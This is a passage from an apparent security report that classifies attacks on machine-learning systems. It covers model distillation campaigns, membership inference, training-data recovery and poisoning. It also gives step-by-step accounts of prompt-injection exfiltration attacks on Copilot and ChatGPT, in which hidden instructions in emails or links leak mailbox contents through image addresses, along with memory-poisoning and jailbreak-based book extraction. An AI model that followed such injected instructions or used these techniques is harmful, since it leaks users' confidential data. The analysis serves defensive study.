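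In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
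|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The rows cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the laboratories by intensity. DeepSeek's daily rate over its two weeks was more than three times Moonshot's average. Alibaba's June and September figures cover overlapping months, so they can't be added together.

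Anthropic also said, without giving counts, that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of them for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way over ten days.

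Several campaigns sought Claude's *reasoning traces*, the working that a model writes before its final answer. These traces are valuable for copying a model because a student model trained on them can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic withholds the full traces, so a laboratory that recovers them has obtained information that customers were not meant to see.

TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories accused in February had responded by publication. Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. In the article, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called distillation a widely used way to compress models and the accusation an attempt to hold back competitors.

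On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), the four companies did not immediately respond, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

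The claim that large-scale copying took place is well supported. Anthropic's description is detailed, three government agencies have made the same accusation, and, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models. But Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the reported counts.

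It is much harder to say how much the copying contributed to any particular model. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, and some pointed to its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report doesn't settle the matter. According to the report, Moonshot's relayed traffic went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different line of models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave it up. A count of exchanges measures what a laboratory collected, which may be very different from what its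 model learned.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on records of people with a rare disease, an insurer that found a patient's record was in the training data would also learn her diagnosis.

The simplest test uses the fact that training makes the loss small on the training examples:

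flag the record as a member if L(f(x; θ), y) < τ

Vassilev and colleagues describe a version that sets the threshold, τ, at the average loss on training examples. Its weakness is that some records are easy for the model. For example, a £4 payment at the customer's usual café will have a low loss whether or not the bank trained the model on it.

Better tests estimate how hard each record is to predict. The attacker trains several *reference models*, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Suppose the café payment has an average loss of 0.02 in models trained on it and 0.03 in the others. A loss of 0.02 in the bank's model is then almost no evidence that the payment was in the training set. If the averages for an unusual payment are 0.1 and 2.0, a loss of 0.1 is strong evidence that the model was trained on it. LiRA, a leading attack of this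 kind, fits a bell curve to each group's outputs and compares how likely the target's output is under each curve.

A single success rate hides how often such a test is wrong. Suppose 1% of 10,000 candidates are members, and a test catches 60% of members but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 60 of the 100 members and 990 of the 9,900 non-members:

share of flags that are right = 60 / (60 + 990) ≈ 6%

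An insurer who acted on these flags would be wrong about 94 of every 100 people flagged. A test that catches only 5% of members but wrongly flags one non-member in 10,000 would flag five members and about one non-member, so roughly five flags in six would be right. This second test misses nearly all members, but it is far more dangerous to the few it identifies. Researchers therefore look at how many members an attack catches when its false-positive rate is very low, because an average over all candidates can make a serious leak look harmless.

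Large language models have proved fairly resistant to membership inference. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran the LiRA attack on models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but in practical settings the chance that it ranked a random member of the training data above a random non-member was below 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5. One likely reason is that language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. The attack also requires training many reference models, which few people could do at the size of today's leading systems.

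Some earlier successes in membership inference came from flawed experiments. Researchers often treated text from before a model's training cut-off as members of the training data and later text as non-members. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a simple classifier could tell such groups apart by their words, without querying the model. An attack can therefore score well on such data by recognising the names of recent events, which indicate when a document was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

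*Property inference* recovers facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with a certain attribute, rather than about any one person in it. A rival seeking the bank's confidential fraud rate could train one set of models on data with 0.1% fraud and another on data with 0.5%, then check which set's outputs are closer to those of the bank's classifier. The bank would lose commercial information even though no customer's privacy suffered.

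### Recovering training text

A language model can sometimes reproduce a passage it trained on word for word. To do so, it must produce every token correctly in turn. If it gives each correct next token a probability of 95%, its chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. For an even chance, it needs to average about 98.6% per token. Ordinary prose is too unpredictable for that unless the model has memorised it.

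Anyone with the model's weights can calculate these probabilities without generating any text. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues did so in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability of the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens exactly for passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. It had memorised much less of most other books.

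Deployed products are harder to test because they hide their output probabilities and often refuse to recite books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four of them the opening of a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text without any attempt to defeat their safeguards, and the researchers recovered 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak. Claude then produced some entire books almost verbatim, with up to 95.8% of the text recovered, whereas GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, in one case after 4.0% of the book.

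These were 2025 models, and the researchers used different settings for each, so the percentages can't be used to compare how much each had memorised. But they show that a model can contain text that it refuses to recite, since Claude had memorised nearly a whole book that its safeguards hid.

Famous novels are a favourable case for the attacker because copies and quotations appear all over the web, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. Researchers can also easily check the output against the book. An attacker looking for unknown private text has to generate a lot of output and work out which parts are real. A membership test can help with this, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites work that reduces training-data extraction to membership testing. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than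 10,000 passages of training text, including some people's contact details.

Recovering a passage from a model is much stronger evidence than a low loss that the passage was in the training data. A model will hardly ever produce several hundred words of a particular book by chance. Failing to recover a book doesn't show that it was absent from the training data, since a model may be unable to reproduce a book it was trained on.

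### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect what a training process produces. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let M be a training process that involves some randomness. M satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be. With ε = 0.1, including a customer's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. The second number, δ, allows a tiny additional chance of leakage, and developers set it close to zero.

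The definition restricts every membership test, including ones nobody has invented yet. If δ is negligible,

share of members caught ≤ e^ε × share of non-members wrongly flagged

The test that identified 60% of members and wrongly flagged 10% of non-members is possible only if e^ε is at least 6, which means ε must be at least about 1.8. With ε = 1, a test with the same false-positive rate could identify no more than 27% of members. In the example where 1% of records are members, fewer than 3% of the records it flagged would be members.

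This protection reduces accuracy, because the process must add enough noise to hide any individual. Suppose the bank publishes how many customers reported fraud. One customer changes the count by at most 1, and a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published number is off by ten on average, which is an error of 0.1% for a region with 10,000 reports and 50% for a village with 20. Rare groups lose the most accuracy, and their members often need the protection most.

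In DP-SGD, the most widely used algorithm for training neural networks with differential privacy, the developer calculates how each example would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together and then adds noise. No example can have a large influence, so the model also learns less from genuine but unusual ones.

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model from September 2025, using differential privacy with ε of at most 2. It found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with training text, but estimated that the model was only about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applied to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people. If information about someone appears in five sequences, the limit on ε for all five together rises from 2 to 10, and because e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the guarantee then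 rules out very little.

Large values of ε are common. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US Census release used 19.61, for which e^ε is over 300 million. The actual leakage may be far below the formal upper limit, which is calculated for the worst case. Developers can estimate a lower limit by inserting made-up records, called canaries, into the training data and testing how well an attacker can detect them.

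Differential privacy protects individual records but nothing else listed in the table at the start of this section. An attacker can copy a differentially private model as easily as any other. Facts about large groups also remain exposed, because the method is designed to let a model learn them. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which differential privacy failed to stop property inference.

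### Query limits and monitoring

Protecting the model itself means controlling what attackers can ask and what the answers contain. Limiting queries per account works against an attacker with only one account. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's campaign at its peak sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A daily limit of 100 per account would have forced it to use about 30,000 accounts to keep up that volume. That is a real obstacle, but Anthropic had already found one reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once. The limit would also have annoyed programmers whose legitimate work takes hundreds of queries a day. Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

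Providers monitor traffic for patterns that no single query reveals, such as tens of thousands of variations on an unremarkable request for careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods and matching timing. Anthropic uses classifiers to find such traffic, tries to trace it to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time, and can demand proof of identity. Monitoring has the same problem with rare cases as membership inference. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, a detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts will flag about 11 honest customers for each copier it catches. It would be tolerable to ask those customers for identification, but not to ban them all.

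A provider can also make each answer less informative. The bank could return "approved" or "declined" without a score, and Anthropic now shows a summary of Claude's reasoning. Someone can still copy what remains visible, and a model has to reveal some of its behaviour for anyone to use it.

### Permitted queries and forbidden copies

If a company pays for its own account, stays within every query limit and trains a competing model on the answers, it has obtained a working copy of the original. Whether that is extraction or ordinary use depends on what the provider was entitled to protect. Fortune (2026) similarly described the February dispute as a question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

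Training a model on answers bought from another model's provider can be seen as ordinary use, because the provider sold the answers and chose what to show. People learn from products they have bought all the time, and if training on another model's output were an attack in itself, many laboratories would be attackers, as China's commerce ministry pointed out. The practice can also be seen as extraction, because millions of answers together can give away the model's abilities even though no single answer does, and the provider priced the answers for people who wanted to use them rather than train a model on them. Anthropic accordingly defines illicit distillation by its scale, secrecy and lack of authorisation, and calls the technique itself legitimate.

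Permission is the best test of extraction, as it was for unauthorised actions. A company that distils a model under licence has not extracted anything protected. Recovering withheld reasoning traces is extraction on any reading, because the provider had hidden them from all customers. The paying company in the example falls between these cases. Its copying counts as extraction only if banning customers from training competitors in the terms of service is enough to make the model's behaviour protected information. As with jailbreaks, anyone counting incidents should say whether they include breaches of the terms. Using false accounts or stolen cards is fraud either way, but it shows how the copier got access and doesn't change what he learned.

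### Leaked instructions

*Prompt extraction* means getting a system to reveal its developer's standing instructions. Telling the model to keep them secret makes a leak less likely but, as with prompt injection, can't rule it out. An attacker can't be sure the extracted text is genuine, because a model may generate plausible but false instructions. If differently worded requests keep producing the same text, it is probably genuine.

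Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers put effort into these instructions and that some are relevant to security. The sensitivity of a leak depends on what the instructions contain. "Be polite and answer briefly" is no use to an attacker. A line telling the bank's agent to approve refunds below £20 without further checks is useful to a fraudster, and a leaked password for the refund system would be far more damaging. Some developers publish their instructions, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps, and reading those is not extraction.

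In the last two cases, the leak exposes a mistake the bank had already made. The bank should never have put the password in text the model could repeat, and it should have used software outside the model to enforce the refund limit. If the bank writes its instructions on the assumption that customers will read them, prompt extraction does little harm beyond letting others copy them.

### Customers' emails

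The agencies refer to "sensitive model information", which doesn't obviously include a customer's email. Under that wording, whether an extracted email counts depends on whether it was in the model's training data or in material the model could look up. Vassilev and colleagues use a wider category, privacy compromise, which covers a model's training data, its weights and any private material it can look up.

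Suppose an attacker gets the bank's agent to show him a customer's message. If the agent found the message by searching a mailbox, this is an unauthorised action, like reading another customer's balance, because the model only passed the message on. If the bank had fine-tuned the model on old correspondence and the model recites the message with the mailbox disconnected, the attacker has extracted training data, because the message came from the model's weights.

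A customer whose message is leaked suffers the same harm whether the bank's agent read it from a mailbox or the model memorised it during training. The bank still has to distinguish the two cases because the remedies differ. In the first, it can withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox within minutes. In the second, withdrawing access leaves the message in the model's weights, and the bank may have to retrain the model without it.

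## Attacks that belong to more than one category

An attacker could take one customer's message from the bank's mailbox and recover another from the model's weights. That attack would involve both an unauthorised action and extraction, and its record should show both. The simplest method is to label each attack with every category that applies, much as NIST's taxonomy lists some attacks under more than one goal. Three labels give 2³ − 1 = 7 possible combinations.

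| Labels | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance effect | Stickers make a road-sign classifier misread a stop sign |
| Unauthorised action | A letter with a hidden instruction makes the bank's agent pay a refund |
| Extraction | A fraud ring copies the bank's classifier by making small payments |
| Performance effect and unauthorised action | Printed glasses make a face-recognition lock accept a stranger |
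| Performance effect and extraction | Mislabelled training pictures make a model misjudge one picture and reveal whether it was trained on that picture |
| Unauthorised action and extraction | A stranger's email makes the bank's agent send him its confidential instructions |
| All three (hard to fill) | A stranger's email makes the agent send him its confidential instructions and save a false note that spoils its later answers |

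The single-label rows depend on two conventions. First, extraction should also be labelled an unauthorised action only if the attacker used a tool, an account or someone's data without permission. Without this rule, one could label all extraction that way, since nobody gave the fraud ring, for example, permission to copy the classifier. Second, the agent's refund should not count as a wrong prediction, because the agent followed an instruction that the customer had no authority to give rather than misjudging her claim.

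When some incidents have several labels, the category totals add up to more than the number of incidents. If a bank logs ten incidents, and four have two labels each and the other six have one, the totals add up to 14.

Overlap can arise in three ways:

- one act has two effects, as when a false match opens a lock;
- one effect makes another possible, as when a copied model helps an attacker plan evasion;
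- people describe the same event differently, as when one person sees manipulation and another sees marketing.

When one effect of an attack leads to another, preventing the first may prevent the second. If people disagree about how to describe an attack, no security control will resolve the disagreement, and whoever keeps the records has to choose a rule for classifying it.

### Face recognition at a locked door

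In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames, for about $0.22 each, that made face-recognition models mistake the wearer for someone else. They used the models' weights to work out the pattern.

They tested two goals. In *dodging*, the wearer wants the model to identify him as anyone but himself. This worked in at least 80% of images for every wearer. Dodging could get a wanted person past a surveillance camera, but it would rarely open a locked door, which opens only for particular people, so dodging normally only degrades performance. In *impersonation*, the wearer wants the model to identify him as one chosen person. If that person is allowed in, the wrong classification also opens the door, which is an unauthorised action.

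Three wearers each tried to impersonate one person on each of two models, making six attempts in all. Two attempts fooled the model in every image, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. The researchers then required a minimum confidence before the model accepted a match, as the operator of a real lock might. The two perfect impersonations still worked every time, the middle two fell to 48% and 75%, and the weakest two stopped working.

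An impersonation that usually fails can still open a lock that allows repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 16% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 58% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.84⁵). The true figure is likely to be lower, because attempts by the same person in the same glasses are probably not independent.

Sharif and colleagues tested models in a laboratory and did not open a real lock. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reports that a Chinese team called RealAI made patterned glasses using a photo of the target and defeated the face recognition of 19 Android phones and a dozen apps. On a phone, a false match leads almost directly to an unlocked screen. The security company IOActive (2025) first looks for a way to unlock a phone with a fake face, then calculates how often the phone accepts it. However, Wang,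 Liu and colleagues, who proposed glasses with infrared lasers, point out that visible patterns often look suspicious and that some earlier attacks had limited success in practice.

The thief with the stolen card also caused both effects. The fraud classifier labelled his payments legitimate, which let him spend someone else's money. Whenever a classifier decides who gets access, a false acceptance can lead directly to an unauthorised action. A second check can separate the two effects. If the door also requires a PIN, the glasses still cause a false acceptance but no longer open the door.

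### Evasion prepared on a copied model

Copying the bank's classifier is the first step in a longer attack, because the fraud ring can use the copy to find frauds that the bank will miss. Suppose 5% of the ring's payments would get through if it chose them blindly. It would need about 1,600 attempts to get 80 through, and the bank would refuse the other 1,520. If the ring instead tests payments on the copy and submits only 100 that pass, and the bank's classifier accepts 80 of those, it gets the same 80 through with only 20 refusals.

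A copy's overall fidelity can overstate how useful it is for finding frauds that the bank's model will miss. A copy might agree with the bank's model on 95% of ordinary payments but much less often on the frauds the ring selects. The ring selects them because the copy misses them, and some of those misses will be errors that the bank's model doesn't make.

Altered inputs often fool both a model and its copy, although in the CIFAR-10 test by Mądry and colleagues, an attack prepared on a copy worked less well than one prepared on the classifier itself. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a review of how defences affect other risks, describes how model owners can use the same property to detect copying. The owner keeps a set of altered inputs that fool its own model and checks whether a suspect model makes the same mistakes.

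Preventing attackers from copying a model would not prevent all evasion. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial face-recognition service, without having its weights or building a copy. They used the service's answers to adjust the glasses. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, though only on digitally altered photos.

### Poisoning that exposes training data

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who can add training data can use it to learn about other people's records. In the paper's simplest case, a classifier gives each picture the majority label among its three nearest training examples. To find out whether a certain picture of a ship was in the training data, the attacker adds an exact copy labelled "ship", an exact copy labelled "truck" and a nearly identical picture labelled "truck".

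- If the original was in the data, the three nearest examples are the original and the two exact copies. The vote is two to one for "ship".
- If it was not, the three nearest are the attacker's own pictures. The vote is two to one for "truck".

He submits the picture, and the answer tells him whether the original was there.

Neural networks have no such clean tie-break, so the researchers attacked them by adding several copies of the target to the training data, all with the same wrong label. The correctly labelled original then becomes an exception to what the model has learned, and exceptions have an unusually strong influence on a model.

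In one example, a network was at least 99.98% confident that a picture showed a ship, whether or not it had trained on the picture. After an attacker added 16 mislabelled copies to the training data, the network's confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was also in the data and at most 2.4% if it was not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the network had trained on the original. Adding correctly labelled copies would not have helped the attacker, because the network would have been confident in both cases.

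| Result | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Members identified when 0.1% of non-members are wrongly flagged (eight copies per target) | 7% | 59% |
| The same, for the 5% of images that were hardest to identify (four copies) | 0.1% | 43% |
| Non-members wrongly flagged when half of the members are identified | 24% | 0.05% |
| Median guesses needed to find a secret six-digit number in a language model's training text | 9,018 | 230 |

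The first three rows come from CIFAR-10, where eight copies made up about 0.03% of the training set. The second row is the most worrying for ordinary people because it shows that poisoning can expose records that would otherwise be almost completely safe.

The attacker in the language-model test had a lot of control, adding 64 passages and choosing the text that came before the secret number. An attacker who knew the preceding text but could not choose it reduced the average number of guesses needed about 3.5-fold.

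This attack uses a performance effect to extract information. The poison makes the model less confident about the target or wrong about it, and the size of that error reveals whether the original was in the training data. Overall accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but the researchers attacked 250 images at once, with up to 4,000 mislabelled copies. An attacker with a single target would probably cause no noticeable drop.

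Tramèr and colleagues also considered two parties, such as hospitals, that train a model together without showing each other their records. One party supplied half the data and gave all of it the same label. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of the other party's records it could identify rose from 9% to 16%. Encrypting the joint computation does not prevent this attack, because the dishonest party follows the protocol and cheats only in the data it supplies.

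### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like a business request to a person, but Copilot will also treat it as an instruction. Microsoft's injection detector does not flag it.
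2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material.
3. Copilot follows the instruction. Its answer includes the web address of an image, with confidential text from the employee's material inside the address. A filter that should remove outside links misses this one.
4. The employee's software fetches the image automatically. It may load images only from approved addresses, but the request goes to an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passes it on.
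5. The attacker reads the confidential text in his own server's log.

The employee had to use Copilot but did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

A related attack, Shadowleak, targeted users who had connected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the service's own computers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might show no trace of it.

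In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another attack on Copilot (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The victim had to click once, on a link that led to Microsoft's genuine website but contained text that Copilot's search page treated as the user's own request. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into an image address. A subject line can be enough to take over an account, because some services put security codes there.

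Microsoft's software made such output harmless only after an answer was complete, so the browser fetched the image while the answer was still appearing. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's address. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

SearchLeak combined one new weakness with two familiar web faults: a badly timed check and an approved service that fetched any address it received. Varonis says the attack needed all three, so fixing any one would have stopped it. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft* describes the case as an example of AI reviving older attack methods that most software now resists.

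The two Copilot attacks need different defences at the point of entry. EchoLeak's instruction arrived in an email, so a system that separates the user's request from retrieved content could have prevented the email from determining Copilot's actions. SearchLeak's instruction arrived as the user's request, so the trusted model in a design like CaMeL would have planned how to carry it out. Restricting where mailbox contents may be sent could have stopped both leaks.

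### Data that belong to the user

EchoLeak and SearchLeak were both unauthorised actions, because the attacker had no permission to read the victim's messages. Neither was extraction of model information, because the model only passed on information from those messages.

EchoLeak could arguably also be labelled as extraction. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the official vulnerability records describe it as information disclosure. The confidential text was also in the model's input when it leaked, so one could say the model held it.

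Text in a model's input should not count as model information for that reason alone, because every document would then count while a model was summarising it. An organisation that wants to count all leaks together can record the loss of confidentiality separately.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of further attacks on Copilot, reports leaks of both user data and system information. Copilot refused to list its tools, but the researcher got it to write their names into a document. This was extraction because the names describe the system's design, though they were not very sensitive.

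He also showed that an instruction hidden in a file could make Copilot save entries in its long-term memory. One entry made it send out any password the user typed in later conversations. Saving the entry and sending the passwords were both unauthorised actions, and the passwords were the user's data. Another entry recorded that the user was 102 years old, which could make later answers wrong.

These demonstrations nearly fill the last row of the table. However, they were separate attacks on one product, and the researcher obtained the tool names by asking for them himself. An attacker could combine them but would rarely need to. For example, someone who wants passwords gains little from knowing the names of Copilot's tools or from giving the user bad answers that might make her suspicious.

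### Buttons that influence recommendations

Some websites have a button for summarising the page with AI, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In 2026 Microsoft reported that some of these requests also included instructions for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Its researchers examined links in emails for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Free tools for making the buttons were available online.

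The technique Microsoft calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning" is prompt injection in the terms used here, because it does not corrupt training data or change the model's weights. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many changed an assistant's recommendations. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

One can describe these buttons in at least three ways. If the assistant later recommends a worse product, its answer is wrong, which is a performance effect. If it saves a preference the user never expressed, the company has changed the user's settings without permission. The company might say that it did neither, because businesses have always tried to influence recommendations and the user chose to click. Microsoft compares the practice to manipulating search results and to adware, which is software that repeatedly shows people unwanted advertisements.

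Clicking a button marked "summarise" is weak evidence that a visitor has permitted anything beyond a summary, because nothing on the button indicates that it will also change what her assistant remembers. If the assistant saves the entry, the unauthorised-action label fits whether or not the company's products are good. Anyone can check whether the entry was saved by looking at the assistant's saved memories.

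The performance label needs more evidence. An investigator could ask the same question many times with and without the memory and compare the answers. A difference would show that the memory had influenced the recommendation. As with the biased scoring of suppliers' bids, showing that the recommendation was wrong would also require a standard for the right answer, such as the lowest price for a fixed list of requirements. A chain in which a saved memory was followed by a demonstrably worse recommendation would get both labels.

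### Defences that increase other risks

Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to altered inputs, but it can also make its training data easier to identify. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested membership inference on CIFAR-10 classifiers. Half of the images tested had been in the training set, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack was right 57% of the time against a normally trained model and 76% against one adversarially trained with PGD. Its gain over guessing was about 3.5 times as large against the PGD-trained model. Across six defences and three image collections, the largest increase was 4.5 times.

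The cause is a gap between old and new images. When the researchers attacked the PGD-trained model, it was right on 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. An attacker can therefore alter a picture slightly and guess that it was in the training set if the model still labels it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this rule would be right about 75% of the time:

(96% + 53%) / 2 ≈ 75%

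The rule would also wrongly flag 47% of non-members, so it would be little use for finding a few members among many non-members. The experiment shows that adversarial training increased leakage on average, but not how many members an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

Duddu and colleagues reviewed research on 56 pairs, each matching one of seven defences with one of eight risks. They found many cases in which a defence against one risk increased another.

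| Defence | Main purpose | Attacks it can make easier |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Resist evasion | Membership inference, recovery of training data, model copying |
| Removing unusual training examples | Resist poisoning | Membership inference on the examples that remain |
| Differential privacy | Protect individual records | Evasion, though some settings may improve resistance |
| Explaining each decision | Reveal bias | Evasion, model copying, membership inference |

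Some defences depend on a weakness in another category. An owner can *watermark* a model by training it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, then look for the same answers in a suspected copy. This is in effect a harmless backdoor, and it works only if the model can learn backdoors. Owners can also check for copies using inputs altered to fool the original model, but adversarial training makes this check less effective because it makes the model harder to fool.

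Duddu and colleagues suggest two common causes, overfitting and memorisation. Overfitting occurs when a model does better on its training data than on new data, and memorisation when a single record strongly affects what the model does. A defence that changes either can affect every attack that relies on it. This explanation fits most of the results they reviewed, but they marked 14 of the 56 pairs as unexplored. *Amulet* (2025), which describes software for testing such interactions, notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them.

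A defence can also help against several categories at once. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, even when other records are poisoned, so Tramèr and colleagues expect it to stop their targeted attack. They tested a simpler version that caps how much loss any one example can contribute during training. A moderate cap greatly weakened the targeted attack but did nothing against the attacker who supplied half the data. With a much tighter cap, membership inference without poisoning did little better than random guessing, but the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%. Poisoning could still make membership inference up to three times as successful under that cap.

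## How the three categories compare with other classifications

Classifying vulnerabilities by effect helps a system's owner compare consequences when a defence reduces one risk and increases another, such as when it leads to a few more leaked records but a few fewer wrong predictions. Categories based on effects should also change less over time, because attackers' techniques change faster than the consequences. The main objection is that engineers repair causes, and they can't work out what to fix from a category that ignores causes.

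### Consequences and repairs

An attack's effect on a system is only a step towards the consequences that the system's owners care about. Allahbakhsh and colleagues separate a system's computing resources, the behaviour of its models and the objectives it serves. The agencies' three effects mostly describe behaviour. If an attacker corrupts the scores of the bank's fraud classifier and of a model that chooses who gets a newsletter, both are performance effects, but the newsletter errors would barely affect the bank.

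The claim that consequences change slowly has better support. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) extended a 2006 scheme that already included attacks on integrity and availability. NIST still used both terms in 2025, after researchers had discovered prompt injection and gradient attacks on neural networks. But the lists of effects have grown. NIST added misuse for generative AI, and few people worried about unauthorised actions by language models until developers gave those models tools. New effects seem to appear when systems gain new abilities, which happens less often than attackers find new techniques.

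The objection about repairs is the strongest of the three. Suppose the bank's classifier missed 20 frauds last month. In 12 cases thieves had adjusted their payments, in five the classifier had learned from false disputes, and in three a supplier had tampered with the weights. A log of effects alone would record all 20 as degraded performance, but the bank needs adversarial training to deal with the adjusted payments, checks on its dispute data to deal with the false disputes, and a comparison of file hashes to catch the tampering.

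The agencies' own advice supports the objection. They list the three effects briefly, then organise their recommendations by stage: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. NCSC likewise built its machine-learning principles around a generic workflow, partly so that they would apply to any type of data or algorithm.

The objection is weaker for controls outside the model. The bank's £20 limit on refunds, for example, works no matter what made the agent pay. Owners can choose such controls knowing only the effect, but to repair the model or its data they also need to know the cause. Allahbakhsh and colleagues, who judge an attack by the objective it violates, still want test reports to name the vulnerable interface and what the attacker was able to do. Recording the cause of each incident as well as its effect takes one extra field.

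### Integrity, availability and NIST's separate circles

Barreno and colleagues had tools such as spam filters and intrusion detectors in mind. Their scheme describes an attack along three axes:

- *influence*: the attacker either changes the training data (a causative attack) or leaves training alone and works on the finished model (exploratory);
- *security violation*: harmful inputs get through as normal (integrity), or the system makes so many errors that it becomes unusable (availability);
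- *specificity*: the attacker aims at particular cases (targeted) or at a broad class of them (indiscriminate).

Three axes with two options each give eight classes, although specificity is a matter of degree. The thief who splits up his purchases makes an exploratory, targeted attack on integrity. The group that files thousands of false disputes makes a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability.

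The agencies' scheme puts both kinds of violation in the same category because both consist of wrong predictions, but this loses a useful distinction. Suppose the bank processes 10,000 payments, ten of them fraudulent. An attack that gets five frauds through adds 0.05 percentage points to the error rate. An attack that makes the classifier block 3,000 genuine payments adds 30 points, and the bank would probably have to switch the classifier off. The influence axis also partly addresses the objection about repairs, because it shows whether to look at the training data. However, the scheme with this axis covers only a narrow range of consequences. Later versions added privacy, but no category was designed for software that sends emails or pays refunds.

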